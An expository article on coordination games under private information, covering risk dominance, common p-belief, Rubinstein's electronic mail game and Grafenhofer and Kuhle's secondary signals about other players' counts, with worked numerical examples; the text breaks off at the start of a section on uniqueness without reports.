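# Coordination under private signals about the payoffs and about other agents' private information

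## Coordination games and beliefs about other players' beliefs

In a coordination game, each player does best by acting as the others do. A depositor who leaves her money in a shaky bank does well if the other depositors stay too, and badly if they run. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2020), in *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games*, point out that currency attacks, asset bubbles and technologies that need a minimum number of users have the same structure. Players rarely know the payoffs for certain. Each has some private evidence about them, and sometimes also about what the other players have seen. These two kinds of evidence can have very different effects on whether people who would all gain from acting together do so.

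### A safe action and a risky one

Two players, Ann and Bob, each choose between a safe action and a risky one. The payoff state, an unknown fact that affects what the actions are worth, is either good or bad. For example, a bank may be sound or unsound. The safe action always pays 0. The risky action pays M if the state is good and the other player also takes it, and otherwise loses L, where M and L are both positive.

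| Ann's action | Good state, Bob risky | Good state, Bob safe | Bad state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | M | −L | −L |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) gives these payoffs to players on a network, and the calculation for two players is the same. If Ann assigns probability π to the state being good and Bob taking the risky action, then the risky action earns her πM − (1 − π)L on average. This is at least 0 exactly when π ≥ L/(L + M), a ratio called the critical belief, q. With L = 2 and M = 1, the values used throughout, q is 2/3. Because π is the probability that both things happen, it reduces to the probability that Bob takes the risky action only if Ann already knows that the state is good.

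The game has strategic complements, meaning that a player's gain from the risky action never falls, and sometimes rises, when the other player takes it. In the good state, Bob's switch from safe to risky raises Ann's gain from −2 to 1. In the bad state, his switch doesn't change her gain.

Now suppose it is common knowledge that the state is good. Both playing risky and both playing safe are then the only Nash equilibria (pairs of actions from which neither player gains by deviating alone) in which nobody randomises. The first is payoff dominant, since it gives both players more. Harsanyi and Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 as a rival way of choosing between equilibria. An action is risk dominant if it is best against an opponent equally likely to play either action. Against such an opponent the risky action earns (M − L)/2, here −1/2, so the safe action is risk dominant. In general,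 the risky action is risk dominant when q is below 1/2, and the safe action when q is above 1/2.

Game theorists call these games stag hunts, after hunters who can catch a hare alone but a stag only together. Dal Bó and colleagues use two such games to show how little payoff dominance may matter. In both games, two players who hunt the stag get 1 each. A player who hunts the stag alone loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second, and the other payoffs are identical. The critical belief rises from 1/3 to about 0.98, so in the second game a 3 percent doubt about the partner makes the stag a bad choice.

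Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, note that the experimental literature has used "coordination failure" for two different outcomes, and both can occur here. Players may settle on the wrong equilibrium, as when both play safe in the good state and each forgoes 1. Or their actions may not match, in which case whoever took the risky action loses 2. A player who takes the risky action more readily to avoid the first failure is more exposed to the second. If both take the risky action and the state turns out to be bad, they have misjudged the payoffs but still coordinated.

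### Knowing the state is not enough

Ann can be unsure about the payoff state and about what Bob will do. The second kind of uncertainty is strategic uncertainty, which Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues define as uncertainty about the purposeful behaviour of other players. It can exist even when the payoffs are known, because the game has two equilibria. With private information, it can be harder to resolve and make caution the only rational choice.

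A Bayesian game is the standard model of private information. Chance draws the payoff state and a signal for each player from a joint probability distribution, called the information structure, which both players know. Each player sees only her own signal and acts. A strategy assigns an action to every signal a player might see. Two strategies form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if each player's action at every signal maximises her expected payoff, given that signal and the other player's strategy. When signals can be ordered from bad news to good, players often use a threshold strategy, choosing the safe action for signals up to some cutoff and the risky action for signals above it.

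Here is a small case, which shortens an infinite example in Morris (1999), *Approximate common knowledge revisited*. Chance draws a number from 0 to 4, all equally likely. The state is bad at 0 and good at every other number. Ann and Bob learn the following:

| Number | State | Ann learns | Bob learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | bad | 0 | 0 or 1 |
| 1 | good | 1 or 2 | 0 or 1 |
| 2 | good | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
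| 3 | good | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | good | 3 or 4 | 4 |

Suppose the number is 4. Both players know that the state is good, and each knows that the other knows it. Will they take the risky action?

Ann and Bob both play safe whatever they hear. When the number is 0, Ann knows that the state is bad, so she plays safe. When Bob hears "0 or 1", he gives the good state a probability of only 1/2, less than the 2/3 he needs, so he plays safe too. When Ann hears "1 or 2", she knows that the state is good, but there is a probability of 1/2 that Bob has heard "0 or 1" and will play safe. The chance that he joins is therefore at most 1/2, so she plays safe. The same reasoning applies to Bob when he hears "2 or 3", and then to Ann when she hears "3 or 4". When Bob hears "4", he knows the number exactly, but he also knows that Ann has heard "3 or 4" and will play safe, so he does too.

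A proof in which caution at one signal forces caution at the next is called a contagion argument. Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989) works the same way. The argument leaves a single equilibrium, in which nobody ever takes the risky action, and it doesn't require any player to be pessimistic or confused. It does require a critical belief above 1/2. If L were only 1/2, q would be 1/3 and Bob would be willing to join on hearing "0 or 1". The argument would then fail at its second step, and there would be an equilibrium in which Ann played safe only at 0 and Bob never did.

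The players would do better knowing less. If neither learned anything about the number, each would give the good state a probability of 4/5. Both could then take the risky action every time and earn an average of 4/5 × 1 − 1/5 × 2 = 2/5 each. Their private information reduces that to 0. Morris likewise concludes from his own example that better information can make coordination harder, because it can destroy the beliefs about other players' beliefs that coordination depends on.

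### Common belief

Beliefs about beliefs, such as what Ann believes Bob believes and what she believes he believes about her beliefs, are called higher-order beliefs. At number 4, the players' higher-order beliefs are right for the first couple of levels and wrong after that. How many levels would have to be right for the players to coordinate?

No finite number of levels of belief is enough in general. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) provides a sufficient condition, common p-belief. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it probability at least p, everyone gives probability at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. In the example, both players give the good state probability at least 2/3 when the number is 2, 3 or 4. Both give probability at least 2/3 to their both doing so only at 3 and 4. The next level holds only at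 4, and the one after that holds at no number, so the good state is never common 2/3-belief. It is common 1/2-belief at every number from 1 to 4, which is the same dividing line as under risk dominance.

Infinitely many levels of belief can't be checked one by one. Monderer and Samet's theorem replaces them with a single condition, which *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) states compactly and extends to continuous signals. An event is p-evident if everyone gives it probability at least p whenever it occurs. The good state is common p-belief in a given situation if and only if some p-evident event F occurs in that situation and everyone gives the good state probability at least p whenever F occurs.

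If F occurs, the good state is common p-belief. Everyone then believes the good state to degree p, and everyone also believes F to degree p. Since F implies the first belief, everyone believes to degree p that everyone believes the good state to degree p, and repeating the step gives every higher order of belief. For the converse, we can take F to be the event that the good state is common p-belief and verify that this event is p-evident.

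F can easily arise from ordinary letters. Suppose that the good and bad states are equally likely, and that someone writes to both players only when the state is good. Each letter arrives with probability 0.95, independently of the other. If Ann receives hers, she knows that the state is good and assigns probability 0.95 to Bob having received his. The same is true for Bob. The event that both letters arrive is therefore 0.95-evident, even though neither player confirms receipt.

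This is why common belief can sustain the risky action. Suppose each player takes it after receiving a letter and plays safe otherwise. If Ann receives a letter, she expects Bob to take the risky action with probability 0.95, well above 2/3, so she takes it too. Without a letter, she thinks the state is very probably bad and plays safe. These strategies form an equilibrium. In the good state, both players take the risky action in about 90 percent of cases, and exactly one does in 9.5 percent. Players can therefore choose different actions in equilibrium because their signals differ.

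The argument has a gap, though, when players are unsure of the payoffs. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, state as a lemma that an equilibrium of this kind exists wherever it is common q-belief that the payoffs are the favourable ones. Their proof assumes that a player who believes this really has those payoffs. In the game of Ann and Bob, a player can believe it and be wrong, and the risky action then loses money. Suppose a fair die determines the state and the signals. On 1 the state is good and both players get an encouraging signal. On 2 the state is bad but both are still encouraged. On 3 the state is good and only Ann is encouraged, on 4 it is good and only Bob is, and on 5 and 6 it is bad and neither is. An encouraged Ann gives probability 2/3 to the good state and 2/3 to Bob's being encouraged, and the same holds for Bob with the roles reversed. By the theorem, the good state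 is therefore common 2/3-belief whenever both are encouraged. But a discouraged player gives the good state only probability 1/3 and stays out. An encouraged player gives probability 1/3 to the state being good *and* the other player being encouraged, and so has to stay out too.

If players know the payoff state whenever they consider the risky action, common q-belief is exactly the right condition for taking it. Morris proves this for a closely related game, and also proves the converse, that reasonable players never take the risky action under a weaker condition. If players don't know the state, the belief at each level must be about the joint event that the state is good and the other player meets the condition. Rospuskova and colleagues define belief this way and show that it yields the equilibrium with the most risky play. Ordinary common belief still works if it is strong enough. Two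 events that each have probability at least p occur together with probability at least 2p − 1, so common 5/6-belief in the good state is enough when the critical belief is 2/3.

Even then, the risky action is possible but not guaranteed. If Bob always plays safe, Ann can do no better than to play safe too, so nobody acting remains an equilibrium however much the players' beliefs improve. The theory also does not require players to reason through endless levels of beliefs. Morris and Shin stress that higher-order beliefs are a way of describing an information structure, and that a simple rule of thumb may lead to the same behaviour.

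### Signals about the payoffs and signals about signals

In most models of coordination, each player gets a single private signal about the payoffs. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, points out that this signal then determines what a player believes about the payoff state, what she believes the other player believes about it, and all her higher-order beliefs. For example, if Ann sees the same evidence about the bank in two cases, she must hold the same beliefs about Bob in both.

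Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2015) loosen this tie in *Observing Each Other's Observations in a Bayesian Coordination Game*. They call a player's private information about the payoffs her primary signal, and add a secondary signal, which is private information about the other player's primary signal. For example, Ann may have noticed that Bob is optimistic about the bank, or that he has misread its accounts.

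The five-number example changes if Ann also gets a secondary signal, a private report of what Bob has heard. She learns nothing new about the payoffs from it, since she always knew whether the state was good. But when she hears "1 or 2", she can now tell whether Bob has heard "0 or 1" or "2 or 3", and she can take the risky action only in the second case. Bob knows that she gets these reports, although he doesn't see them. So when he hears "2 or 3", he can count on her to take the risky action, and the chain of caution stops there. There is now an equilibrium in which both take the risky action at 2, 3 and 4, for an average payoff of 3/5 each. The all-safe equilibrium also remains. If the report is sometimes wrong, the new equilibrium still exists as long as the error rate is no more than 1/3.

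A public signal would also break the chain, but in a different way. Everyone sees a public signal and knows that everyone else sees it. If someone announced the state to both players together, the good state would therefore be common knowledge whenever it occurred, and the risky action would be sustainable at 1 as well. Levin describes a model in which players want their actions to be close both to the truth and to one another's. They rely on public information more than its accuracy alone would justify, because it also indicates what the others think. A secondary signal isn't shared in this way, because Bob never learns what Ann saw of his information, and Ann knows that he doesn't.

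Secondary signals are easier to confuse with correlation between primary signals, which also lets Ann draw conclusions about Bob. If she hears "1 or 2", she can work out that he is equally likely to have heard "0 or 1" or "2 or 3". But she reaches the same conclusion every time she hears "1 or 2", whereas a secondary signal lets her tell those occasions apart. Ann's choice depends on the probability she assigns to each signal Bob might have after seeing her own, and more correlation does not reliably make her surer of him. *Similarity of Information in Games* (Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar, 2026) gives an example of a bank run in which two depositors' signals become more correlated while a depositor with a middling signal becomes less confident that the other will do as she does.

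## The electronic mail game: private messages about the payoffs

In the five-number example, Ann and Bob learn only a little about what the other has heard. Exchanging more information may not help them coordinate. In Rubinstein's electronic mail game of 1989, they can exchange confirmations without limit, and they still never take the risky action.

The game comes from the coordinated attack problem in computer science. Two generals are camped on hills overlooking an enemy. They win if both attack and suffer a disaster if only one does, and their messengers may get lost. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, explain that if neither general may ever attack alone, no system of unreliable messages allows them to attack at all. This requirement forbids even a one-in-a-million risk. Rubinstein's players instead maximise their average payoff, so they will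 accept a small risk for a good enough prize.

### Messages and counts

The payoffs are again L = 2 and M = 1, which give a critical belief of 2/3. The two states are equally likely. Only Ann learns the state.

If the state is good, Ann's computer automatically sends a message to Bob's. Bob's computer automatically confirms it, Ann's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message fails with probability e, independently of the others, and the first failure ends the exchange. Each player then sees how many messages their own computer has sent. These counts, T1 for Ann and T2 for Bob, are the players' primary signals. Lederman (2017) works through this game with e = 0.1 in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*.

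| T1, T2 | State | Message that failed | Probability | With e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | bad | none sent | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | good | Ann's first | e/2 | 0.05 |
| 1, 1 | good | Bob's first | e(1 − e)/2 | 0.045 |
| 2, 1 | good | Ann's second | e(1 − e)²/2 | 0.0405 |
| 2, 2 | good | Bob's second | e(1 − e)³/2 | 0.03645 |

The list continues in the same way forever. Suppose Ann's count is t ≥ 1. Either her last message failed and Bob's count is t − 1, or it arrived, his reply failed, and his count is t. The second case needs one more successful delivery, so it is 1 − e times as likely as the first. Ann therefore gives the first case probability 1/(1 + (1 − e)) = 1/(2 − e). Bob makes the same calculation when his count is at least 1, because either his last message failed or Ann's reply to it did.

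With e = 0.1, the probability of the earlier break is 10/19, or about 53 percent, and it stays above one half however small e is. Even if a message fails only one time in a thousand, Ann knows that something failed because she has heard nothing back. The two possible failures are almost equally likely, and she can't tell from her own count which one occurred. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2018) shows that a secondary signal about Bob's count can bring back equilibria with risky play.

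### The induction

When Ann's count is 0, she knows that the state is bad and plays safe. When Bob's count is 0, either the state is bad or Ann's first message failed, and he gives the bad state a probability of 10/11. He plays safe too, because even if he were sure that Ann would take the risky action in the good state, his expected payoff from taking it himself would be 10/11 × (−2) + 1/11 × 1 = −19/11.

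When Ann's count is 1, she knows that the state is good, but with probability 10/19 Bob's count is 0 and he will play safe. Even if Bob were certain to join her when his count is 1, joining would give her an expected payoff of 10/19 × (−2) + 9/19 × 1 = −11/19, so she plays safe. When Bob's count is 1, Ann's count is also 1 with probability 10/19, so by the same calculation he plays safe too. The same reasoning then applies to Ann at 2, Bob at 2, and so on for every higher count. Even after twenty deliveries, when both players know that the state is good, know that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, both still play safe.

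The argument works at any failure rate as long as the critical belief is at least 1/2, because at each step the other player joins with probability at most (1 − e)/(2 − e), which is always less than 1/2. With a critical belief of 1/3 it would fail, as in the five-number example, but here at Ann's count of 1.

The induction also relies on Ann playing safe in the bad state. With the payoffs above she has to, since the risky action then loses 2 whatever Bob does. In Rubinstein's own version, two players who both take the risky action in the bad state get 0, and neither would gain by switching to safe. Grafenhofer and Kuhle point out that this allows a second equilibrium, in which both players take the risky action at every count. Rubinstein's uniqueness result therefore covers only equilibria in which Ann plays safe in the bad state. This restriction is unnecessary if joint risky play in that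 state has a negative payoff, because the second equilibrium then disappears.

Ann and Bob would both gain from a binding agreement. Suppose Ann agreed to take the risky action whenever the state was good, and Bob agreed to take it whenever he received a message. Ann would earn 0.35 on average (0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 2) and Bob 0.45, compared with 0 each in equilibrium. But when her count was 1, Ann would expect to lose by keeping the agreement.

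Morris and Shin attribute the failure to two features of the game. The players can't commit before they see their counts, and a player who stays out doesn't share the losses of one who acts alone. Suppose a player who stayed out in the good state also lost 2 when the other acted alone. The critical belief in that state would fall from 2/3 to 2/5, Ann would be willing to act at count 1, and the agreement would become an equilibrium.

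### Almost common knowledge

If messages never failed, the good state would be common knowledge whenever it occurred. The players could then take the risky action in every good state and earn 1/2 each on average. With any failure rate above zero, they earn 0. Yet a low failure rate seems to bring them very close to common knowledge, because each delivered message adds a level to what the players know about each other's knowledge. In the good state, an average of (1 − e)/e messages arrive before one fails, which is 9 for e = 0.1 and 999 for e = 0.001.

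By the standard of common p-belief, the players are far from common knowledge. Morris and Shin show that the good state is never common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more. Once the first message arrives, both players believe with probability at least p that the state is good. For both to believe that both believe it, Ann must also have received a confirmation, because without one she thinks there is only a 9/19 chance that Bob received her message. Each further level requires another message, so however many arrive, belief fails at some level and the players never have the common 2/3-belief they need.

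This can happen even if the good state is almost certain from the start. Suppose that the state is bad only one time in a hundred and that 1 percent of messages fail. If Bob hears nothing, he gives the good state a probability of only about 1/2, so he plays safe, and caution spreads as before. If 10 percent of messages fail, silence probably means that a message was lost, and Bob still gives the good state a probability of 91 percent. There is then an equilibrium in which Bob always takes the risky action and Ann takes it whenever the state is good, but it disappears if the failure rate falls to 1 percent.

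When the critical belief p is below 1/2, information can disrupt coordination much less. Morris and Shin cite a result of Kajii and Morris for this case. If the players start from the same probabilities and the bad state has probability δ, the good state is common p-belief with probability at least 1 − δ(1 − p)/(1 − 2p), whatever messages the players exchange. For δ = 0.01 and p = 1/3, this lower bound is 98 percent.

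### A cap on the number of messages

The players would do much better with a single message and no confirmation. Ann would learn nothing from silence, as with the unconfirmed letters in the earlier example. She would believe the message had arrived with probability 0.9 and would take the risky action, and Bob would take it too if he received the message.

Rubinstein noted that the game again has several equilibria if the number of messages is limited. *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game* (De Jaegher, 2007) describes the new equilibrium, in which each player takes the risky action only after receiving every message that the limit allows. The argument for caution still applies at lower message counts, but not to the sender of the last permitted message, who doesn't expect a reply. With e = 0.1 and a limit of K messages, both players take the risky action in a fraction 0.9^K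 of good states, which is 90 percent for one message, 35 percent for ten and less than 0.003 percent for a hundred.

The cap also helps explain the discontinuity. Coordination in the good state becomes certain as e falls to zero with any fixed cap, but disappears as the cap rises with any fixed e. Rubinstein's game has no cap, so only the second limit applies.

Ann and Bob would disagree about the best cap, because whoever sends the last message risks acting alone. In the good state, Ann earns an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 and Bob 0.9 with a cap of one, while Ann earns 0.81 and Bob 0.63 with a cap of two. De Jaegher (2015), in *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multi-Player Electronic Mail Game*, finds that members of larger groups, by contrast, may coordinate while requiring only a few of the available confirmations.

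Morris and Shin accept that the original system of endless confirmations is artificial and that generals would be foolish to choose it. But people often can't choose how they receive information, and noisy private signals about the payoffs, as in global games, can have the same effect.

Coordination can fail even when a single message is certain to arrive. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, the message arrives either instantly or after a short, fixed delay, with equal probability, and the generals have no common clock. With the payoffs above, each general gains 1 per second while both attack an unprepared enemy, and loses 2 per second while attacking alone. Ann won't start until she is sure that Bob has started, so she has to allow for the delay. Bob has to allow for an instant message, which Ann would have sent only at the moment he received it. Ann must therefore wait longer after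 sending the message than Bob waits after receiving it, while Bob must wait at least as long as Ann. Both conditions can't hold, so neither general ever attacks.

### Messages that players choose to send

People usually decide for themselves whether to reply. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) made messages voluntary and costly, and found several equilibria. In one, players ignore the messages. In another, Ann sends a single message when the state is good, and Bob acts on it if it arrives. In others, they exchange longer strings of confirmations.

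Paying attention to messages is also costly. In de Jaegher's slightly modified version, each player decides in advance when to listen. Nobody incurs a cost to listen for a message that won't come or to send one that nobody will hear. So if both players expect the exchange to stop after three messages, it does, just as if the number of messages were capped. When the costs are small enough, there is an equilibrium for every length of exchange up to the technical maximum.

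Players can therefore end up exchanging far more confirmations than they need. If Bob won't act until he has received many messages, Ann wants confirmation that they arrived, and he then wants to know that she received his confirmations. Binmore and Samuelson tested whether the equilibria are evolutionarily stable, which broadly means that a population playing an equilibrium can resist a small group that behaves differently. The test eliminates only the equilibrium in which players ignore the messages.

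De Jaegher argues that the long exchanges survive only because each confirmation proves receipt, whereas in ordinary conversation people can say "OK" without having heard anything. Suppose Bob misses Ann's first message and sends no confirmation, but then gets a second message from her. Because sending a message lowers her payoff, she would have no reason to send it if the state were bad or if she planned to play safe. Bob should therefore conclude that the state is good and that she plans to take the risky action, and he should take it too. But if he would do so anyway, Ann doesn't need to wait for his confirmation, and the long exchange breaks down. Among equilibria that use messages in this way, only those with one message, or one message and one confirmation, are consistent with this reasoning.

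Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and also when more than two players meet publicly but never all together. He suggests that it may still fail when players choose whether to communicate. Balbus, Greinecker and colleagues (2025), in *Interim Correlated Rationalizability in Large Games*, show that similar effects can occur in a population so large that no single player affects the outcome.

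### Players who don't complete the induction

Playing safe after a long exchange of confirmations seems absurd. Lederman illustrates this with generals who explain to their queen that they didn't attack because seventeen messages weren't enough. A general might more sensibly think that anyone would attack after three messages, so the other general will, and so he should too. In laboratory experiments, many people take the risky action after a few messages.

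Lederman replies that the induction requires both players to be rational, to be certain that both are rational, to be certain that both are certain of this, and so on without end. Suppose instead that Bob thinks Ann is reckless enough, with probability 0.6, to act at count 1 even though she would expect to lose 11/19, and that otherwise she acts only from count 2 onward. When his own count is 1, he expects her to act with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 9/19 = 15/19. The risky action then earns him 7/19 on average, so taking it is rational.

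Ann can rationally act at count 2 without being reckless if she thinks that Bob probably has this belief about her. Lederman shows that similar doubts can sustain coordination no matter how many levels up they first arise. Rubinstein's theorem is still correct, but it assumes that players have no doubts about each other's reasoning at any level, and few real people can be that sure.

Dulleck (2002), in *The E-Mail Game Revisited*, studies players who skip some of the steps because they don't keep an exact count. In a simple case, Ann counts exactly, while Bob notices only whether he has received any messages. If he has, the probability that his first confirmation failed and Ann's count is still 1 is only 0.1. Suppose Ann plays safe at 1 and takes the risky action from 2 onwards. Bob then expects her to take the risky action with probability 0.9, so he takes it too. When Ann's count is 2,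 she knows that Bob has received a message and will take the risky action, so she can safely take it as well.

The all-safe equilibrium remains, but in the new equilibrium both players take the risky action in 81 percent of good states, and this share rises smoothly to 100 percent as e falls to zero. Bob could even count exactly up to fifty and treat anything higher as "many". The players would then need a much longer exchange before they took the risky action, but they would nearly always complete one if the failure rate were low enough.

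## Adding a private signal about the other player's signal

Dulleck's players escape the chain of caution by keeping a rougher count. Grafenhofer and Kuhle instead give the players more information. Each player has her own count and a private report of the other player's count. In the story of the two generals, one general might notice that his messenger is off to a good start, which makes the message more likely to arrive.

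The counts T1 and T2 are still the primary signals. Bob also receives a secondary signal, a report Z2 that equals Ann's count with probability 1 − ψ and is one too high with probability ψ. Ann receives a report Z1 of Bob's count with the same error rate, and the errors are independent. Neither player sees the other's report.

The main model in the 2015 preprint picks the first sender at random, and an appendix covers the original protocol from Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), in which only one of the two players is informed about the state. The original protocol is the better place to start. Ann and Bob never take the risky action there without the reports, so any equilibrium with risky play must be due to the reports.

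### One player follows her count, the other follows the report

Grafenhofer and Kuhle prove that, for small enough ψ, every positive whole number n has an equilibrium in which Ann takes the risky action when her count is at least n + 1. In the same equilibrium, Bob takes it when his report is at least n + 1 and his own count is at least n.

This example uses n = 1 and e = ψ = 0.1, with L = 2, M = 1 and a critical belief of 2/3 as before. Ann needs a count of at least 2 to take the risky action. If her count is 0, the state is bad and she plays safe. If it is 1, Bob takes the risky action only if his report is wrong, so he joins with probability at most 0.1 and she plays safe. If it is 2 or more, Bob has sent at least one message, and his report is at least 2 because it is never too low. He is certain to join, so she takes the risky action.

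Bob has to work out whether Ann's count has reached 2:

| Bob's count | Bob's report | Ann's count | Probability that Ann takes the risky action | Bob's action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 0 or 1 | 0 | safe |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | safe |
| 1 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.89 | risky |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | risky |
| 2 or more | any | 2 or more | 1 | risky |

He is in doubt only when his count is 1 and his report is 2. Either Ann's count is 1 and the report is wrong, or her count is 2 and the report is right. Before he sees the report, a count of 2 is 1 − e times as likely as a count of 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her count is only 1 is therefore

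ψ / (ψ + (1 − e)(1 − ψ)) = 0.1/0.91 ≈ 0.11.

Bob's expected payoff from the risky action is about 0.89 × 1 − 0.11 × 2 = 0.67, so he takes it. The same cases arise at higher counts for larger n.

The preprint's appendix simplifies this probability to ψ, which is exact only if messages never fail. The error has little effect. By the exact formula, Bob is willing to act as long as ψ is at most (1 − e)M/(L + (1 − e)M), which is about 0.31 here, compared with 1/3 under the simplified formula.

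In this equilibrium, both players take the risky action when the first two messages arrive, which happens in 81 percent of good states. Bob takes it alone in 0.9 percent of good states, when his confirmation fails to arrive and his report is wrong. The discontinuity in Rubinstein's game also disappears, because for any fixed ψ below 1/3, the share of good states in which both players take the risky action rises to 100 percent as e falls to zero.

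Bob's report affects his action only when his count is 1. At every other count he can already tell what Ann will do. This one effect is enough to stop the contagion argument, which fails if any step fails. Ann doesn't use her own report in this equilibrium, so she wouldn't pay anything for it.

The report does have to be fairly accurate. If the probability ψ that it is one too high lies between 0.31 and 2/3, all-safe play is again the only equilibrium. Suppose Ann plays safe at every count up to 1. When Bob's count is 1 and his report is 2, he thinks the probability that her count is 2 is below 2/3, so he plays safe. If his report is 3, he knows that her count is 2. But she doesn't know that he knows it, and she gives this error a probability of only ψ, which is too low for her to take the risk. She therefore plays safe at a count of 2 as well, and the argument continues to higher counts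 as before. Once ψ reaches 2/3, the report is one too high often enough that Bob can correct for it, and risky play becomes possible again.

Accuracy also matters for private signals about what the other player is doing. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (2019), also by Grafenhofer and Kuhle, finds several equilibria when such signals are precise and only one when they are poor.

### From 47 to 89 percent

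The reports also create common 2/3-belief in the good state, which Morris and Shin showed the original exchange never does. When Bob's count is 1, he thinks the probability that Ann received his confirmation is only 9/19, about 47 percent. A report of 2 raises that probability to 89 percent.

Whenever Ann's count is at least 2, she is certain that it is, and Bob gives this event a probability of at least 0.89. Monderer and Samet call such an event 0.89-evident. Both players also know in this case that the state is good, so the good state is common 0.89-belief, well above the 2/3 that they need.

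All the levels of belief now follow from a single fact about Ann's count. Ann knows this fact, and Bob is well informed about it. She only has to know that he gets a report and how reliable it is; she doesn't need to see it.

### Other kinds of error

The result doesn't depend on the assumption that a report is never too low, even though that assumption is why Ann can be certain that Bob will join. Suppose instead that a report is one too high with probability 0.05 and one too low with probability 0.05. Ann still takes the risky action if her count is at least 2. Bob takes it if his count is at least 2, or if his count is 1 and his report is at least 2.

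When Ann's count is 2, the worst case for her is that Bob's count is 1. He then takes the risky action with probability 0.95, so she still takes it. When Bob's count is 1 and his report is 2, the probability that Ann's count is 1 is 0.05/0.86, or about 6 percent, so he takes the risky action. Both players take it in 80.6 percent of good states, and exactly one does in 0.9 percent, much as before.

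Because the error in Grafenhofer and Kuhle's version is one-sided, Ann never acts alone, and Bob bears all the losses from mismatched actions. With errors in both directions, they bear roughly equal shares.

Reports may also fail to arrive. Suppose only Bob can get a report, he gets it with probability r, and it is always accurate. If his count is 1 and he has no report, he plays safe. When Ann's count is 2, she expects him to join with probability 9/19 + (10/19)r. This reaches 2/3 when r is 11/30, or about 37 percent. So even a report that usually fails to arrive can sustain the equilibrium, because Ann already sees a 47 percent chance that Bob's count is high enough for him to join without it.

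### Swapping the roles

For the original protocol, Grafenhofer and Kuhle consider only equilibria in which Ann follows her count. The roles can also be reversed, so that Bob takes the risky action whenever his count is at least 1, and Ann takes it when her count and her report are both at least 1.

If Bob has received a message, Ann's count and report are both at least 1, so he can be sure she will join. If he has received nothing, she joins only if her report is wrong, so he plays safe. Ann is in doubt only when her count and report are both 1. In that case, the probability that Bob's count is 0 is again 0.1/0.91, or 11 percent, so she joins.

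This is better for both players. The table shows the results when the state is good, with e and ψ both 0.1.

| Equilibrium | Both risky | Exactly one risky | Ann's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All safe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ann follows her count (n = 1) | 81% | 0.9% | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Bob follows his count | 90% | 1% | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The players can act sooner under a rule based on Bob's count, because his count reaches 1 after one delivery, while Ann's reaches 2 only after two.

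The players could do better still if Ann acted in every good state and Bob acted on any report of at least 1, because both would then take the risky action in all good states. But this requires Bob to act on a report of 1 even when he has received no message. In that case, either Ann's message failed, or the state is bad and the report is wrong. With both error rates at 0.1, the probability that the state is bad is about 53 percent, so Bob plays safe.

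For this equilibrium to exist, ψ must be at most eM/(L + eM), or about 0.048 when e is 0.1. Bob relies on the report here for information about the payoff state as well as about Ann. The more reliable the messages are, the more accurate the report must be, because silence is then stronger evidence of a bad state and the report has to outweigh it. In the equilibria with n of at least 1, Bob already knows that the state is good when he relies on the report, so he needs it only for information about Ann and it can be much less accurate.

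### A random first sender

In the preprint's main model, a fair coin decides whose computer sends the first message in the good state, and neither player learns the outcome. Ann's count may be one above Bob's, equal to it or one below it, and the players' positions are symmetric.

Ann can still follow her count while Bob follows his report, or the other way round. Bob is uncertain when his count is 1 and his report is 2, because either both counts are 1 or Ann's is 2. Equal counts can now arise with either player as first sender, while Ann's count can exceed his only if she started. The probability that the report is wrong therefore rises from 11 to about 20 percent. He tolerates an error rate of at most (1 − e)M/(2L + (1 − e)M), which is about 0.18. The preprint has a minus sign in this denominator where there should be a plus, so its limit of 0.29 is too high.

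There are also symmetric equilibria, in which each player takes the risky action when her own count and her own report are both at least n + 1. For n = 1, a player with a count of 2 and a report of 2 believes there is about a 6 percent chance that the other player's count is only 1. If the other player's count is 2, the other player's report is also at least 2, so she takes the risky action.

Not every pair of cutoffs works. Suppose both players acted exactly when they had a count of at least 2 and a report of at least 3. A player with a count of 3 and a report of 2 could work out that the other's count was exactly 2. The other's report would then be at least 3, so the other player would certainly act. The first player would want to act too, but under the rule she plays safe.

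Grafenhofer and Kuhle describe the choice among these equilibria as a coordination game in how the players evaluate their information. If Ann's action depends on her own count, Bob does best to concentrate on his report of that count. If Bob's action depends on that report, Ann can predict it from her own count. How well they predict each other therefore depends on both the equilibrium and the accuracy of their signals.

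Who needs a report depends on which fact the players are coordinating on. If it is that Ann's count has reached 2, Ann knows whether it is true and Bob needs a report. If it is that both counts have reached 2, each player knows their own count and needs a report about the other's. Neither the payoffs nor the information gives a reason to choose one fact over the other, so the players need a common understanding of which one to use.

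The equilibria exist for every combination of sufficiently small e and ψ, whichever kind of signal is more precise. Grafenhofer and Kuhle contrast this with public signals, which restore multiple equilibria only if they are precise enough relative to the private ones, and with global games, where very precise private information about the payoffs tends to leave a single equilibrium. In their model, all the equilibria remain as e and ψ both fall to zero.

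### Is all-safe play unique without the reports?

Grafenhofer and Kuhle say the reports turn a game with one equilibrium into a game with many. This is correct for the original protocol, where L > M is enough for the uniqueness result. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) restates that result under the same assumption. The preprint makes the same claim for a random first sender, but its proof contains a mistake, and the claim is false for the payoffs in the running example.

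Suppose there are no reports and Ann's count is 1. Four histories are possible, shown here with e = 0.1:

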